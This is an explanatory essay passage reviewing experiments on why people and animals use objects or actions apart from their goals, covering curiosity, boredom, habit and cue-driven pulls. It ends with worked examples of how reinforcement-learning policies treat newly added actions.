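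Curiosity about what the puzzle would do explains the monkeys' behavior much better on the first day than on the last, when each monkey had already opened the same puzzle many times. Their motivation to use the puzzle therefore probably did not depend on food or, by the last day, on curiosity about the outcome. It may still have depended on boredom. A researcher could test this by giving the puzzle to monkeys that already had companions and plenty of familiar things to do.

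Harlow and colleagues attributed the behaviour to a "manipulation drive" that might be as basic as hunger. Like Lewin's needs, this drive explains little unless there is evidence for it other than the behaviour itself.

### Is wanting to have an effect a goal?

In 1959, the Harvard psychologist Robert White proposed a more specific motive, which Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* calls his most famous contribution. He argued against theories like Clark Hull's, which, according to Psych Web, treated all motivation as a way to reduce uncomfortable states such as hunger.

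White observed that animals explore and handle things when they are fed, rested and safe, so bodily needs do not start the behaviour. It also does not end with an act, like eating, that satisfies a need. It often increases stimulation, which an animal trying to reduce tension should avoid, but it is too selective and persistent to be just a release of energy. It usually leaves the animal able to deal with its surroundings. White inferred that animals and children have a motive to affect their surroundings, which he called *effectance*, and that they enjoy a feeling of efficacy when they succeed. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the "pleasure of being a cause".

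The last step of White's argument is the least secure. Play can make an animal competent even if the animal doesn't want competence, just as fruit supplies vitamins to animals that only want something sweet. White partly allowed for this by distinguishing the biological benefit, competence, from what the animal got at the time, a feeling of efficacy.

Effectance is a goal only if it is more specific than a disposition to do whatever an object allows, which would just be another name for the object's pull. If animals seek effects that they cause themselves in particular, they have that disposition before they encounter the object, and a monkey that opens a puzzle is pursuing a goal in the sense used here.

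There is some evidence that babies enjoy causing things to happen. John Watson and Craig Ramey (1972) hung mobiles over the cots of eight-week-old babies. Some babies could turn their mobile by pressing their heads against a pillow, while for others it turned by itself or stayed still. Only the babies who controlled the mobile pressed more as the days passed. They may have done so just because they liked to see it move, but their mothers also reported a lot of smiling and cooing, more than the mothers of babies whose mobiles turned by themselves. This suggests that the babies enjoyed causing the movement as well as seeing it.

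Deci and Ryan (2000) distinguish needs from goals. They hold that three basic psychological needs, for competence, autonomy and relatedness, give goals their motivating force. On this view, a monkey forms the goal of opening the puzzle only when it sees the puzzle, but it already had the need for competence that makes opening the puzzle attractive. Its motivation is then independent of every specific goal it had before, but not of its standing desires, if a need counts as one.

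### Alone with a shock button

In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left students alone for 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock, but the instructions said this was entirely up to them. They had all felt the shock beforehand, and 42 of the 55 said they would pay something out of a hypothetical five dollars to avoid feeling it again.

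The main analysis left out the other 13 participants. The University of Virginia's *Doing Something is Better Than Doing Nothing for Most People, Study Shows* reports that 12 of the remaining 18 men (67 per cent) and 6 of the 24 women (25 per cent) shocked themselves at least once. One man shocked himself 190 times, but most of those who shocked themselves did so only once or twice.

The exclusions did not create the result. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* that 25 of the original 55 students shocked themselves, and that the result also held among the 27 who both rated the shock as unpleasant and said they would pay to avoid it. But this means that only about half of the students clearly disliked the shock. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Is thinking really aversive?* that even those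 who said they would pay gave it an average rating of 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. So the result is less puzzling than it first sounds, because the students were mostly doing something slightly unpleasant once or twice in a quarter of an hour.

Wilson's team thought the students found it hard and unpleasant to entertain themselves by thinking, and the shock gave them an escape. If so, pressing the button served a goal. Fox and colleagues objected that the students who pressed it did not report unpleasant thoughts, and enjoyed the 15 minutes about as much as the others. When asked why they pressed it, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity or interest and 4 mentioned boredom.

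Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that every participant had already felt the shock, and that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards. The first point is unconvincing, because one participant wanted to see whether the shock would be as painful the second time, and they couldn't have learned that from feeling it once. The second point is fair, although it would apply equally to reports of boredom.

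Eder and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in four experiments. They first adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, which left less doubt that people minded it. They also labeled the buttons so that participants knew what each one did.

| Experiment | Buttons | Tried every button beforehand? | Length of wait | People who shocked themselves | Median number of shocks |
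|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, familiar, strong and random shocks | No | 15 minutes | 62 of 70 | 10 |
| 2 | The same four | Yes | 15 minutes | 47 of 59 | 22 |
| 3 | No shock, and mild, familiar and strong shocks | Yes | 15 minutes | 30 of 34 | 28 |
| 4 | Familiar shock only | Yes | 6 minutes | 54 of 91 | 1 |

Across the four experiments, men were not significantly more likely than women to shock themselves, so the large sex difference in the original study may have been partly due to chance.

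In the third experiment, most people also gave themselves shocks, though they should have chosen the button that did nothing if they wanted to escape from thinking with as little discomfort as possible. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found a painful shock more distracting. The fourth experiment is more informative about whether people pressed to escape from thinking. The researchers gave some people pleasant topics to think about and others unpleasant ones, which changed their mood but made no significant difference to how many pressed the button.

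Eder and colleagues think that curiosity is a better explanation. They note that a smaller share of people shocked themselves in the second experiment, after trying all the buttons (79.7 per cent), than in the first (88.6 per cent). This is weaker evidence than they suggest. Treating 88.6 per cent as an exact figure, rather than an estimate from 70 people, gives their test result (z = 1.95). An ordinary comparison of the two groups, with the same statistical correction, gives z = 1.15. If trying the buttons made no difference, a drop at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. The median number of shocks also more than doubled, although people should have had less left to be curious about. Some may have been curious about how much they could stand, but if curiosity covers repeated presses of a familiar button, it is very hard to rule out as an explanation.

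The timing of the presses is evidence against boredom as the motive. On average, people first pressed a button after 47 seconds in the third experiment and after 29 seconds in the fourth, and they pressed most often in the first few minutes. If they were pressing to relieve boredom, they should have pressed more as the wait went on, unless they were bored from the start. Early presses are consistent with curiosity, but also with the possibility that seeing the button was enough to make people want to press it.

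Participants may also have thought that the researchers wanted them to press. The instructions said that they could press several times, once or not at all, and in the last two experiments the researchers excluded five people who had not understood that pressing was optional. But participants who understood this could still have thought that the researchers hoped they would press. A research assistant had attached an electrode to each participant's arm and carefully adjusted the shock, which must have made the buttons seem important. A better test would leave a shock button in the room as if it belonged to another experiment, similar to the incidental test that Shallice and colleagues devised for utilization behaviour.

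### What if people are less bored?

In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, Havermans, Vancleef and colleagues (2015) varied boredom by having people watch a documentary for an hour in one session and a single clip from it over and over in another. People were more inclined to shock themselves during the repeated clip. In a parallel experiment with M&M's instead of shocks, people also ate more during the repeated clip. The researchers concluded that bored people mainly want to escape monotony and don't need the escape to be pleasant.

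Later experimenters offered bored people a pleasant alternative. Volunteers spent 15 minutes on a writing task and could play a recording of birdsong or a screaming pig whenever they liked. Those who had to type the same word over and over played the pig about 5 more times, on average, than those with a more ordinary writing task, and the birdsong about 13 more times. So boredom made people play both recordings more, especially the birdsong, as we would expect if they were looking for relief.

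Boredom therefore explains much of what made pressing the shock button seem independent of people's goals. A bored person already wants something to happen, and the button was the only thing provided in Wilson's experiment that could make something happen. But boredom probably doesn't explain every press. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 146 people to watch a repeated clip, a documentary or a film drama, and 79 of them shocked themselves at least once. Because the assignment was random, only about a third were watching the repeated clip. Even if all of those people shocked themselves, about 30 others did so while watching something more interesting. They may have been curious, or thought that the researchers expected it.

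### Pens that might give a shock

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) tested curiosity by changing what people knew. They left students waiting in a room with prank pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. For half of the students, coloured stickers showed which pens these were. The others knew only that some pens gave shocks. The students who didn't know which pens gave shocks clicked more pens and got more shocks.

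In a second experiment, every student had pens that would certainly give a shock, pens that certainly wouldn't, and pens that might. According to Eder and colleagues' summary, students clicked the uncertain pens most often. They also clicked pens that were certain to shock them, but much less often.

This design has an advantage over the shock-button experiments because all the pens allow the same action. If students clicked only because they noticed that a pen was clickable, the stickers should have made no difference. Uncertainty must therefore explain the extra clicks on the uncertain pens. Boredom and perceived instruction can't easily explain the difference, since each student had all three kinds of pen and the same permission to click them.

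Curiosity about the outcome explains the clicks on the predictable pens less well. But the students were killing time and knew they were allowed to click, and many people click pens out of habit. Some may not have trusted the stickers, just as some of Eder's participants said they mistrusted the set-up. The number of clicks on the predictable pens is therefore an upper limit on how many the mere possibility of clicking caused, and the true number may be zero.

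Hsee and Ruan found a similar effect with sounds. Students could click buttons on a screen to hear running water or fingernails on a blackboard. On some screens most of the buttons were labelled, and on others most were marked with a question mark. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 of the 48 buttons and felt worse afterwards than the other group, who clicked about 28. The discomfort alone doesn't show that the students' desires failed to explain what they did, because an action can have an ordinary motive and still leave someone worse off.

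### The urge to jump

Some people who stand on a high bridge or roof feel an urge to jump even though they do not want to die. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that heights are dizzying because of the possibility of jumping, and wrote that a person with vertigo fears throwing themselves over the edge more than falling over it. If the urge is what it seems to be, it draws people towards an action that conflicts with almost everything they want.

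Jennifer Hames and colleagues (2012) called this the *high place phenomenon* and asked 431 students about it. Students who had thought about suicide were more likely to report the urge, but many who had never done so reported it too. The researchers suggested that these students had misread a safety signal. On their account, fear makes a person step back from the edge before they can think. They then notice that the railing is sound and they were in no danger of falling. To explain why they stepped back, they conclude that they must have wanted to jump.

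If this is right, the only pull was away from the edge, not towards jumping, and it served the person's goal of staying alive. Like the patients who said that they had wanted to use an object, people may sincerely report an urge that they have inferred from a movement they already made.

Hames and colleagues found that students who were more afraid of their own anxiety symptoms were more likely to report the urge. This fits their explanation, since such people may pay more attention to the alarm signal. It also fits a simpler account, similar to James's theory of action, in which the thought of jumping comes first and frightens the person into stepping back. A survey that relies on memory can't establish whether the thought or the step back came first. Researchers could test this by measuring people's posture near a real or virtual edge and asking them to signal when they feel the urge. If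 Hames and colleagues are right, people should start to move back before they signal.

Tobias Teismann and colleagues (2020) found that the urge to jump was also common in two German samples, including among people who had never had suicidal thoughts. This supports the claim that the urge need not express a wish to die, but it does not test whether misread signals cause it. Boredom and perceived instruction seem irrelevant. Curiosity about jumping is a possible explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with how frightening people find the urge. The urge is therefore a better candidate than the shock button for a pull that is independent of people's goals, but the evidence consists of people's memories of a feeling.

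### Reminders that cost more than they earn

Low confidence matters most when people use a tool that helps, but not enough to make up for what they give up to use it. Sam Gilbert and colleagues (2020) studied this with a memory game in which participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember to move certain circles to particular edges. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each circle they remembered, or set reminders and earn fewer points for each.

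Suppose that someone remembers 60 per cent of the special circles unaided and 96 per cent with reminders (these numbers are invented). If each circle remembered unaided is worth 10 points, the person earns an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per circle. To earn the same average with reminders, they need 6 ÷ 0.96 = 6.25 points for each remembered circle. If the game offers only 5, they average 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points per circle with reminders, 1.2 fewer than unaided. The researchers estimated each person's break-even value from their actual accuracy and compared it with the value at which the person began to choose reminders.

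People chose reminders more often than would have earned them the most points, even when the points were worth money. Those who underestimated their memory tended to do this more. In the example, someone who thinks they will remember only 45 per cent of the circles expects 4.5 points from memory, so they would prefer reminders at 5 points. Such a person is pursuing the goal of a high score and is wrong only about their memory.

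Changing people's confidence, through feedback or easier practice, also changed how often they set reminders. This is better evidence than a correlation that low confidence causes some of the overuse. But the researchers concluded that mistaken confidence did not explain all of it. When they told participants which option would probably earn more, the overuse disappeared. Participants may have corrected a mistake, or they may have just followed the advice.

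Saving effort is another possible motive. Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) paid some people according to their score and others a fixed amount. Those paid by score overused reminders less, but still overused them. Some people seem to accept a lower score to avoid the work of remembering, and to do so less when the score matters more to them. Wanting to avoid that work is a standing desire that the points don't measure, like the clerk's possible pleasure in printing labels.

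Low confidence and a wish to save effort therefore explain much of the overuse that seemed independent of people's goals. The rest might come from an attraction to reminders themselves, but the game can't show this because it has no equally useless second tool for comparison. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, since people had practised with reminders and knew what they did.

### The hammer and the nail

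Many people would describe the clerk's behaviour with a familiar saying about hammers. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote in 1964 that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding, and called this the *law of the instrument*. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow suggested that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

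Neither of them reported an experiment. The saying describes how people often behave, and it is compatible with most of the explanations considered so far. The boy may enjoy noise, wonder what will happen when he hits a vase, or have nothing else to do. In Maslow's version, the hammer is the only tool, so using it on a screw may be the best available choice.

One could test the saying by giving some children a hammer and others an equally new toy, showing them exactly what each does, and then setting them a task that neither object helps with. If the children with the hammer still pounded things much more than the others played with the toy, we would need an explanation specific to hammers, though it might be that pounding is more fun.

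Kaplan was mainly concerned with scientists rather than children. Scientists tend to choose problems that suit the techniques they are good at. They have usually spent years learning these techniques and have often succeeded with them, so past reward and habit could explain the preference even if a technique is wrong for the problem.

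## Does past reward or habit supply the pull?

A scientist who has succeeded with one technique for twenty years may keep using it because she still wants the kind of result it gives, or only because she always has. To find out which, we would have to make her stop wanting such results and see whether she kept using the technique. Psychologists have run the equivalent test on rats, using food as the reward.

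### The devaluation test

A hungry rat quickly learns to press a lever for food pellets. It seems to press in order to get the pellets, and Adams and Dickinson devised the *outcome-devaluation test* to check this. In the test, as described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), researchers take the rat away from the lever and make the pellets unattractive, either by letting it eat as many as it likes or by giving it lithium chloride so that it associates them with nausea. Then they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

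If pellets still arrived, the rat might press less because it discovered that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it will press less for the unwanted food only if it remembers that the lever produced that food and takes into account that it no longer wants it.

Moderately trained rats press the lever less once they no longer want the pellets, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Researchers call this a *habit* and think the surroundings now trigger the movement directly. The overtrained rat's pull towards the lever therefore doesn't depend on any present desire for pellets, but it exists only because pressing produced pellets many times before.

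### Can repetition do the same to people?

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that habit can supply the pull. People trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack even after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day pressed less. Until 2018 this was the only published experiment in which longer training made people's actions more habitual. De Wit's team tried five times to produce the same effect.

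| Experiment | Action | How the researchers removed the value | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Took away one earpiece | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | Press a key to win coins | Announced that some coins now cost points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
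| 3A | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | Let people eat their fill of one snack | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| 3B | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | Let people eat their fill of one snack | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

Experiment 3A followed Tricomi's procedure closely. Sixty-four people came to the laboratory after six hours without food. A pattern on the screen showed them which button was active and which snack it earned, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for four sessions a day for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it, and pressed the buttons for another three minutes without receiving any rewards.

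Compared with the end of training, the one-day group made 0.42 more presses per second for the snack they still wanted and 0.24 fewer for the other, a difference of 0.66. The three-day group made 0.44 more and 0.40 fewer, a difference of 0.84. If longer training had built habits, the difference should have been smaller in the three-day group. The data were about four times as likely if the length of training had no effect as if it had one.

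The other experiments gave similar results, but one finding from the noise experiment is hard to explain by a habit that grows with practice. People who had 48 trials per signal responded to the devaluation differently from people who had 4, but people who had 96 did not.

People kept pressing to some extent for the unwanted snacks, possibly from a habit already formed on the first day. A result from the end of experiment 3B makes that less likely. When told to respond quickly and only for the snack they preferred, people pressed on about 22 of 27 occasions for that snack and on fewer than 3 of 27 for the other. Much of the earlier pressing was probably due to how people had understood the task, since they could easily stop.

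De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days may be far too short a time to form one. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to keep their goals in mind. Healthy people may also form habits but override them. Someone who fails the test may therefore have a strong habit or just weak control over what they do, which limits what the test can show.

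Habits may be easier to find outside the laboratory. In a field experiment described in the same paper, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a game on people's phones did produce habits that depended on the length of training. But the most engaged players, who had the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried another test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and again found no sign of habit formation. So habit can explain a pull that doesn't depend on present desires, but a few thousand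 repetitions do not reliably create a habit.

### Cues for food that people no longer want

A cue can also strengthen an action that a person learned without it. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the standard three-part design. For example, people first learn that a blue light means chocolate and a red light means popcorn. Next, with no lights, they learn that the left key earns chocolate and the right key earns popcorn. Finally, the lights come back and people can press either key. They tend to press the left key when the light is blue. They never practiced pressing the left key under a blue light, so such practice can't explain their choice.

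The usual explanation resembles James's theory of action. The light brings chocolate to mind, and that thought triggers the movement that used to produce chocolate. If the thought alone is enough, the light should trigger the movement even in someone who doesn't want chocolate.

In *Working for food you don't desire*, Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2014) tested this by teaching people which key earned chocolate and which earned popcorn, then letting them fill up on one of the two. Without cues, people pressed less for the food they had filled up on. But a cue for either food still increased pressing for it, whether or not they had filled up on it. The cues also made people press more vigorously in general. The researchers suggested that this is why people surrounded by reminders of food seek it even when they have had enough.

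People who are full of chocolate can still want another piece, so Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, made the food disgusting. Their participants learned to press one key for crisps and another for popcorn. They then tasted both foods, one of which the researchers had coated with ground cloves and olive oil, and were told, falsely, that they would have to eat everything they won. A picture of the spoiled food as it looked before it was coated still made people choose its key about 13 percentage points more often than a grey rectangle did. A picture of the good food raised choice of the other key by about 19 points. The two effects did not differ significantly.

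This looks like a pull towards something people disliked. But people already chose the good food about 74 per cent of the time when they saw the grey rectangle, so a picture of the good food could add at most 26 percentage points. The picture of the spoiled food had much more room to change choices. Two effects of similar size might therefore hide a real influence of value.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that a picture of crisps makes people believe crisps are more likely to be available, and that people weigh this belief against how much they want each food. An example shows how such a belief could lead someone to choose food covered in cloves. Suppose that popcorn is worth 5 to someone and spoiled crisps are worth −2. A key's value is the chance that its food is available multiplied by what the food is worth. Suppose also that people sometimes press the worse key, but less often when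 the better key has a bigger advantage. The last column gives the approximate results of the experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

| Picture | Believed chance of crisps and of popcorn | Value of crisps key | Value of popcorn key | Advantage of popcorn key | People's choice of the good food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | 10%, 90% | −0.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 93% |
| Grey rectangle | 50%, 50% | −1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 74% |
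| Crisps | 90%, 10% | −1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 61% |

The picture of crisps makes the popcorn key less attractive because popcorn now seems hard to get. As a result, people choose the crisps key more often, although most still avoid it. This explanation works only if spoiled crisps aren't too unpleasant. If they were worth −8, the popcorn key's advantage under the crisps picture would rise to 7.7, and the picture should make people choose crisps less often.

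Two further experiments favoured the belief account more directly. In the second, both keys earned cashew nuts, but one also earned crisps and the other popcorn. The researchers spoiled the crisps and the popcorn, then showed people pictures of cashews and crisps together. If thoughts of food simply triggered movements, people should have preferred the key that had earned both foods. Instead, they avoided it, presumably because they did not want the crisps.

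In *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018) disputed whether results like these apply to ordinary transfer, suggesting that showing two pictures at once might encourage people to deliberate. Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues replied in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* with a version that showed one cue at a time. Forty students learned that each of two keys earned two foods, and that each of four colours meant one of the foods. The researchers then spoiled one food per key, so that without a cue people had no reason to prefer either key. Colours for the good foods increased pressing on the matching key. Colours for the spoiled foods had no such effect and reduced pressing overall.

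Each key in this version earned two foods, which may also have encouraged deliberation, but the result is still hard to reconcile with any theory in which cues work regardless of value. Lee Hogarth, a co-author of both papers, had already led a more direct test of the belief account. In *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies*, Hogarth, Retzler and colleagues (2014) told people who smoked or drank that a cue for a drug did not mean that the matching key was more likely to be rewarded, and the cue stopped affecting their choices. If the cue had worked through an automatic link between thought and movement, this explanation should not have removed its effect.

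Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Robert Rescorla, who found in 1994 that cues for a devalued food still influenced rats when neither action had an advantage beforehand. His rats may not have disliked the food enough, or may not have learned which action earned which food. In people, *Satiety does not abolish Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer but accelerates devaluation in humans* describes an experiment in which a machine dispensed real food during the task. The main result, stated in the title, is closer to Watson's, though fullness is again a milder treatment than cloves.

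If the belief account is right, transfer in people depends much more on goals than it first appeared to. On that account, the participants wanted good food but were mistaken about what the pictures indicated, as an agent might be mistaken about how useful a tool is.

### Wanting, liking and salt

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have a different explanation of how cues can move an animal towards something it doesn't enjoy. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", the attraction of a reward and its cues. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not involve a conscious desire or a plan. In the 1990s they found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would not seek food but still made the facial movements that indicate enjoyment when sugar reached their tongues.

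"Wanting" also depends on the state of the body. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that a cue for food combines with hunger to produce motivation, so the same cue is much less attractive to an animal that has eaten. If cues became attractive only gradually through rewards, a new bodily need should make no difference until the animal had tasted the food in that state.

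Researchers can test this with salt because laboratory rats are almost never short of sodium, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, so a need for it can be entirely new to them. In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), a lever slid into the cage just before each squirt of intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found the salt repulsive and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it and nibbled it, though they had not tasted salt since their need began. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, other studies also show that rats seek salt when depleted for the first time, without a chance to learn its new value.

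Past reward can't explain this pull, because nothing pleasant had ever followed the lever. The pull depended partly on past learning, since the rats knew that the lever came before salt, and partly on their need for salt, which began before they saw the lever again. That need explains why the lever became attractive but not why the rats handled it, since nibbling a lever is a poor way to get salt.

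### Handling the cue itself

Animals often do this with cues for food. In the usual procedure, a lever enters the cage for a few seconds and then food arrives in a tray, whatever the rat does. When the lever appears, some rats go to the tray (*goal-tracking*), while others approach and handle the lever (*sign-tracking*). *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that Pavlov might have seen his dogs walk up to the bell if he had not restrained them.

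Sign-trackers are as able as the other rats to learn that the lever predicts food, according to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*. For sign-trackers, however, the lever also attracts attention, increases the motivation to seek food and becomes something they will work to obtain. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* says that drugs that block dopamine prevent sign-tracking but not goal-tracking, so the two responses also differ in the brain.

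The rats might handle the lever because food always follows, which could reward the handling as if it had produced the food. David and Harriet Williams tested a similar idea with pigeons in 1969. A key lit up before grain arrived, but pecking the key cancelled the grain. Many of the pigeons kept pecking, and so kept losing food they wanted. This is among the clearest evidence that a pull can work against an animal's current goal.

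It is less clear how far sign-tracking depends on wanting the reward. The main finding of *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* is that sign-tracking persists after the reward is devalued. But *Quantifying Individual Variation* describes sign-tracking as the product of the cue's acquired value and the animal's bodily drive, and the salt experiment fits that description. Perhaps a new bodily need changes a cue's attraction more readily than a change in the food does.

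Sign-tracking also depends on what the animal can do with the cue. According to *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, it is more likely to develop towards something with a definite location that the animal can manipulate, such as a lever, while diffuse cues tend to produce goal-tracking. So the lever's affordances seem to influence whether the rat is drawn to it, as well as what the rat does when it gets there. But in these experiments, those affordances attract the rat because the lever is connected with food. We would need a further explanation for why chimpanzees join sticks when there is no food to reach.

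### An object with no history

A clerk who has never seen a label-maker has no habit of using one and hasn't learned to associate it with reward. Past reward can explain the pull only if what the clerk learned from other things carries over to the label-maker. It might carry over because the label-maker has buttons, and pressing buttons has usually produced something useful.

Learning can carry over to a new action. In another experiment by Hogarth and colleagues, people learned that a key would not earn beer while a certain picture was on the screen, so they pressed it less. The picture then also made them press a different beer key less. In general transfer, a cue for one reward can even increase actions that earn other rewards. *Diet and obesity effects on cue-driven food-seeking* gives the example of a cue for juice that makes people press more for both M&Ms and crisps. But in each case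 people had already learned what the keys earned, whereas the clerk has not learned what using the label-maker earns.

If generalisation explains the clerk's behaviour, a new object should attract people more when it resembles things that have rewarded them. The attraction should also grow as using the object itself brings rewards, whereas curiosity should be strongest at the start and fade as people find out what the object does. If people are strongly drawn at first sight to something unlike anything that has rewarded them, that would count against past reward as the explanation.

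Resemblance is so easy to find that this explanation could fit any result. People may have been rewarded for trying new gadgets in general, in which case the label-maker resembles every earlier gadget simply by being new. (Training that rewards tool calls might teach a language model something equally general.) To test the explanation, a researcher would have to control people's history with gadgets. For example, half of a group could receive ten unfamiliar gadgets that work well, and the other half ten that are useless. Everyone would then get the same eleventh gadget and a job that it can't help with. If past reward supplies the pull, people whose earlier gadgets worked should use the eleventh more.

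## What does a trained agent do with an action it has never had before?

Researchers can decide what an artificial agent has done before, what earned it a reward and how it chooses among its actions, whereas they can't control a person's lifetime of experience with gadgets. In simple cases, we can calculate how the agent will treat a new action.

Most such agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Many agents do this by keeping a score for each action that estimates how much reward will follow. If a designer adds an action after training, the agent has no experience of it, so something other than experience has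 to set the action's first score.

### Adding a third action

Take the earlier example of an agent with two ways of doing a job, worth 10 and 8 points, that gains a third worth 7. Suppose it has learned the first two values accurately and has never tried the new action. (The settings below are invented.)

A *softmax* policy divides each action's score by a "temperature", which controls how random the choices are, and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of the result. At a temperature of 2, the two old actions get weights of e^(10/2) ≈ 148.4 and e^(8/2) ≈ 54.6, so the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. When a new action is added, the agent has learned nothing about it, but will choose it 0.5 per cent of the time if its first score is 0, 14 per cent if the score is 7, and 42 per cent if the score is 10.

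Softmax never gives an action a probability of zero, so the number of new actions matters too. If there were ten new actions, each with a score of 7, the agent would choose one of them 62 per cent of the time, even though it scores them all below both old actions. Its average would fall from 9.5 points per job to 7.9.

Other policies always choose the action with the highest score. A designer can get such an agent to try new things with *optimistic initial values*, which means starting each untried action with a score higher than it probably deserves. Suppose a familiar action has a score of 10 and earns 10 points per use, while a new action earns 7 but starts with a score of 15. If each use moves the new action's score halfway towards 7, the score falls to 11 and then to 9, so the agent goes back to the familiar action after two uses. If each use moves the score only a tenth of the way,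 the agent takes ten uses to go back, and earns 30 points less than it would have earned from the familiar action.

An *upper-confidence* policy adds a bonus to each action's score that is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried. A common formula for the bonus is c√(ln N ÷ n), where N is the number of jobs so far, n is the number of times the agent has used the action, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 2, and the agent has used the 10-point action 90 times and the 8-point action 10 times. An untried action has an unlimited bonus, so the agent tries the new one immediately. The new action's total is then 7 + 2√(ln 101 ÷ 1) ≈ 11.3, compared with about 10.5 for the 10-point action, so the agent uses the new one again. After the second use, its total falls to about 10.0, and the agent goes back to the 10-point action. An action's bonus grows slowly while it goes unused, and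 the agent tries the new one again around job 240.

Finally, a *greedy* policy that has no such encouragement and gives the new action an initial score of 0 would never try it, even if the action were worth 13.

| Policy | First score of the new action | Uses in the next 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, scores fixed | 7 | 2.8 on average |
| Softmax, scores fixed | 10 | 8.4 on average |
| Optimistic, moves halfway to each result | 15 | 2 |
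| Optimistic, moves a tenth of the way | 15 | 10 |
| Upper-confidence | None needed | 2 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

All these agents have the same goal, and the new action is worth the same to each. They use it differently only because of how the designer built the policy and set the first score.

### When does trying the action serve the goal?

As the earlier example showed, trying a new action serves the goal if enough jobs remain for the agent to benefit from what it learns. An optimistic or upper-confidence agent may try the action without calculating whether doing so serves the goal. Its designer built it to explore because exploring earns more reward across the problems the designer expects.

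The habit can still be wasteful. Here the new action always gives 7 points, so the first use reveals everything, and the slow optimistic agent gains nothing from its other nine uses. New actions attract this agent independently of its goal in the sense that the extra uses don't raise its score. The cause, which a count of uses wouldn't show, is a slow learning rate combined with a mechanical form of curiosity.

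The softmax agent with accurate scores, by contrast, uses the 7-point action less often than the 8-point one. This is the pattern of ordinary error, and the action's newness makes no difference. Newness does matter when the action's first score is 10, because the agent then uses the worst action as often as the best until learning corrects the score.

### Agents built for changing sets of actions

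Real agents choose among hundreds of actions in many situations, and their designers don't usually set each action's first score by hand. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) studied agents that receive new actions several times during their lives. They point out that an agent could ignore the new actions, but would then miss any benefit from them. They expect an agent that uses the new actions to perform worse at first, because it doesn't know when they are appropriate.

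Their solution splits the policy in two. One part chooses roughly what kind of change to bring about, and the other finds an available action that produces such a change. The second part learns without rewards, by predicting which action led from one situation to the next. When new actions arrive, only the second part needs new parameters.

The researchers tested this in a maze with 256 possible movements and in two simulated recommendation systems, one for 1,498 video tutorials and one for 1,843 software tools. In each case the agent started with a fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. The better version of their method performed almost twice as well as two simpler agents. One of these started learning from scratch after every change. The other kept its old policy and gained extra parameters for the new actions. It preserved what it had learned but was slow to benefit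 from the new actions, which suggests that neglecting new actions can be as much of a problem as being drawn to them. The researchers don't expect their own method to work when new actions are unrelated to old ones.

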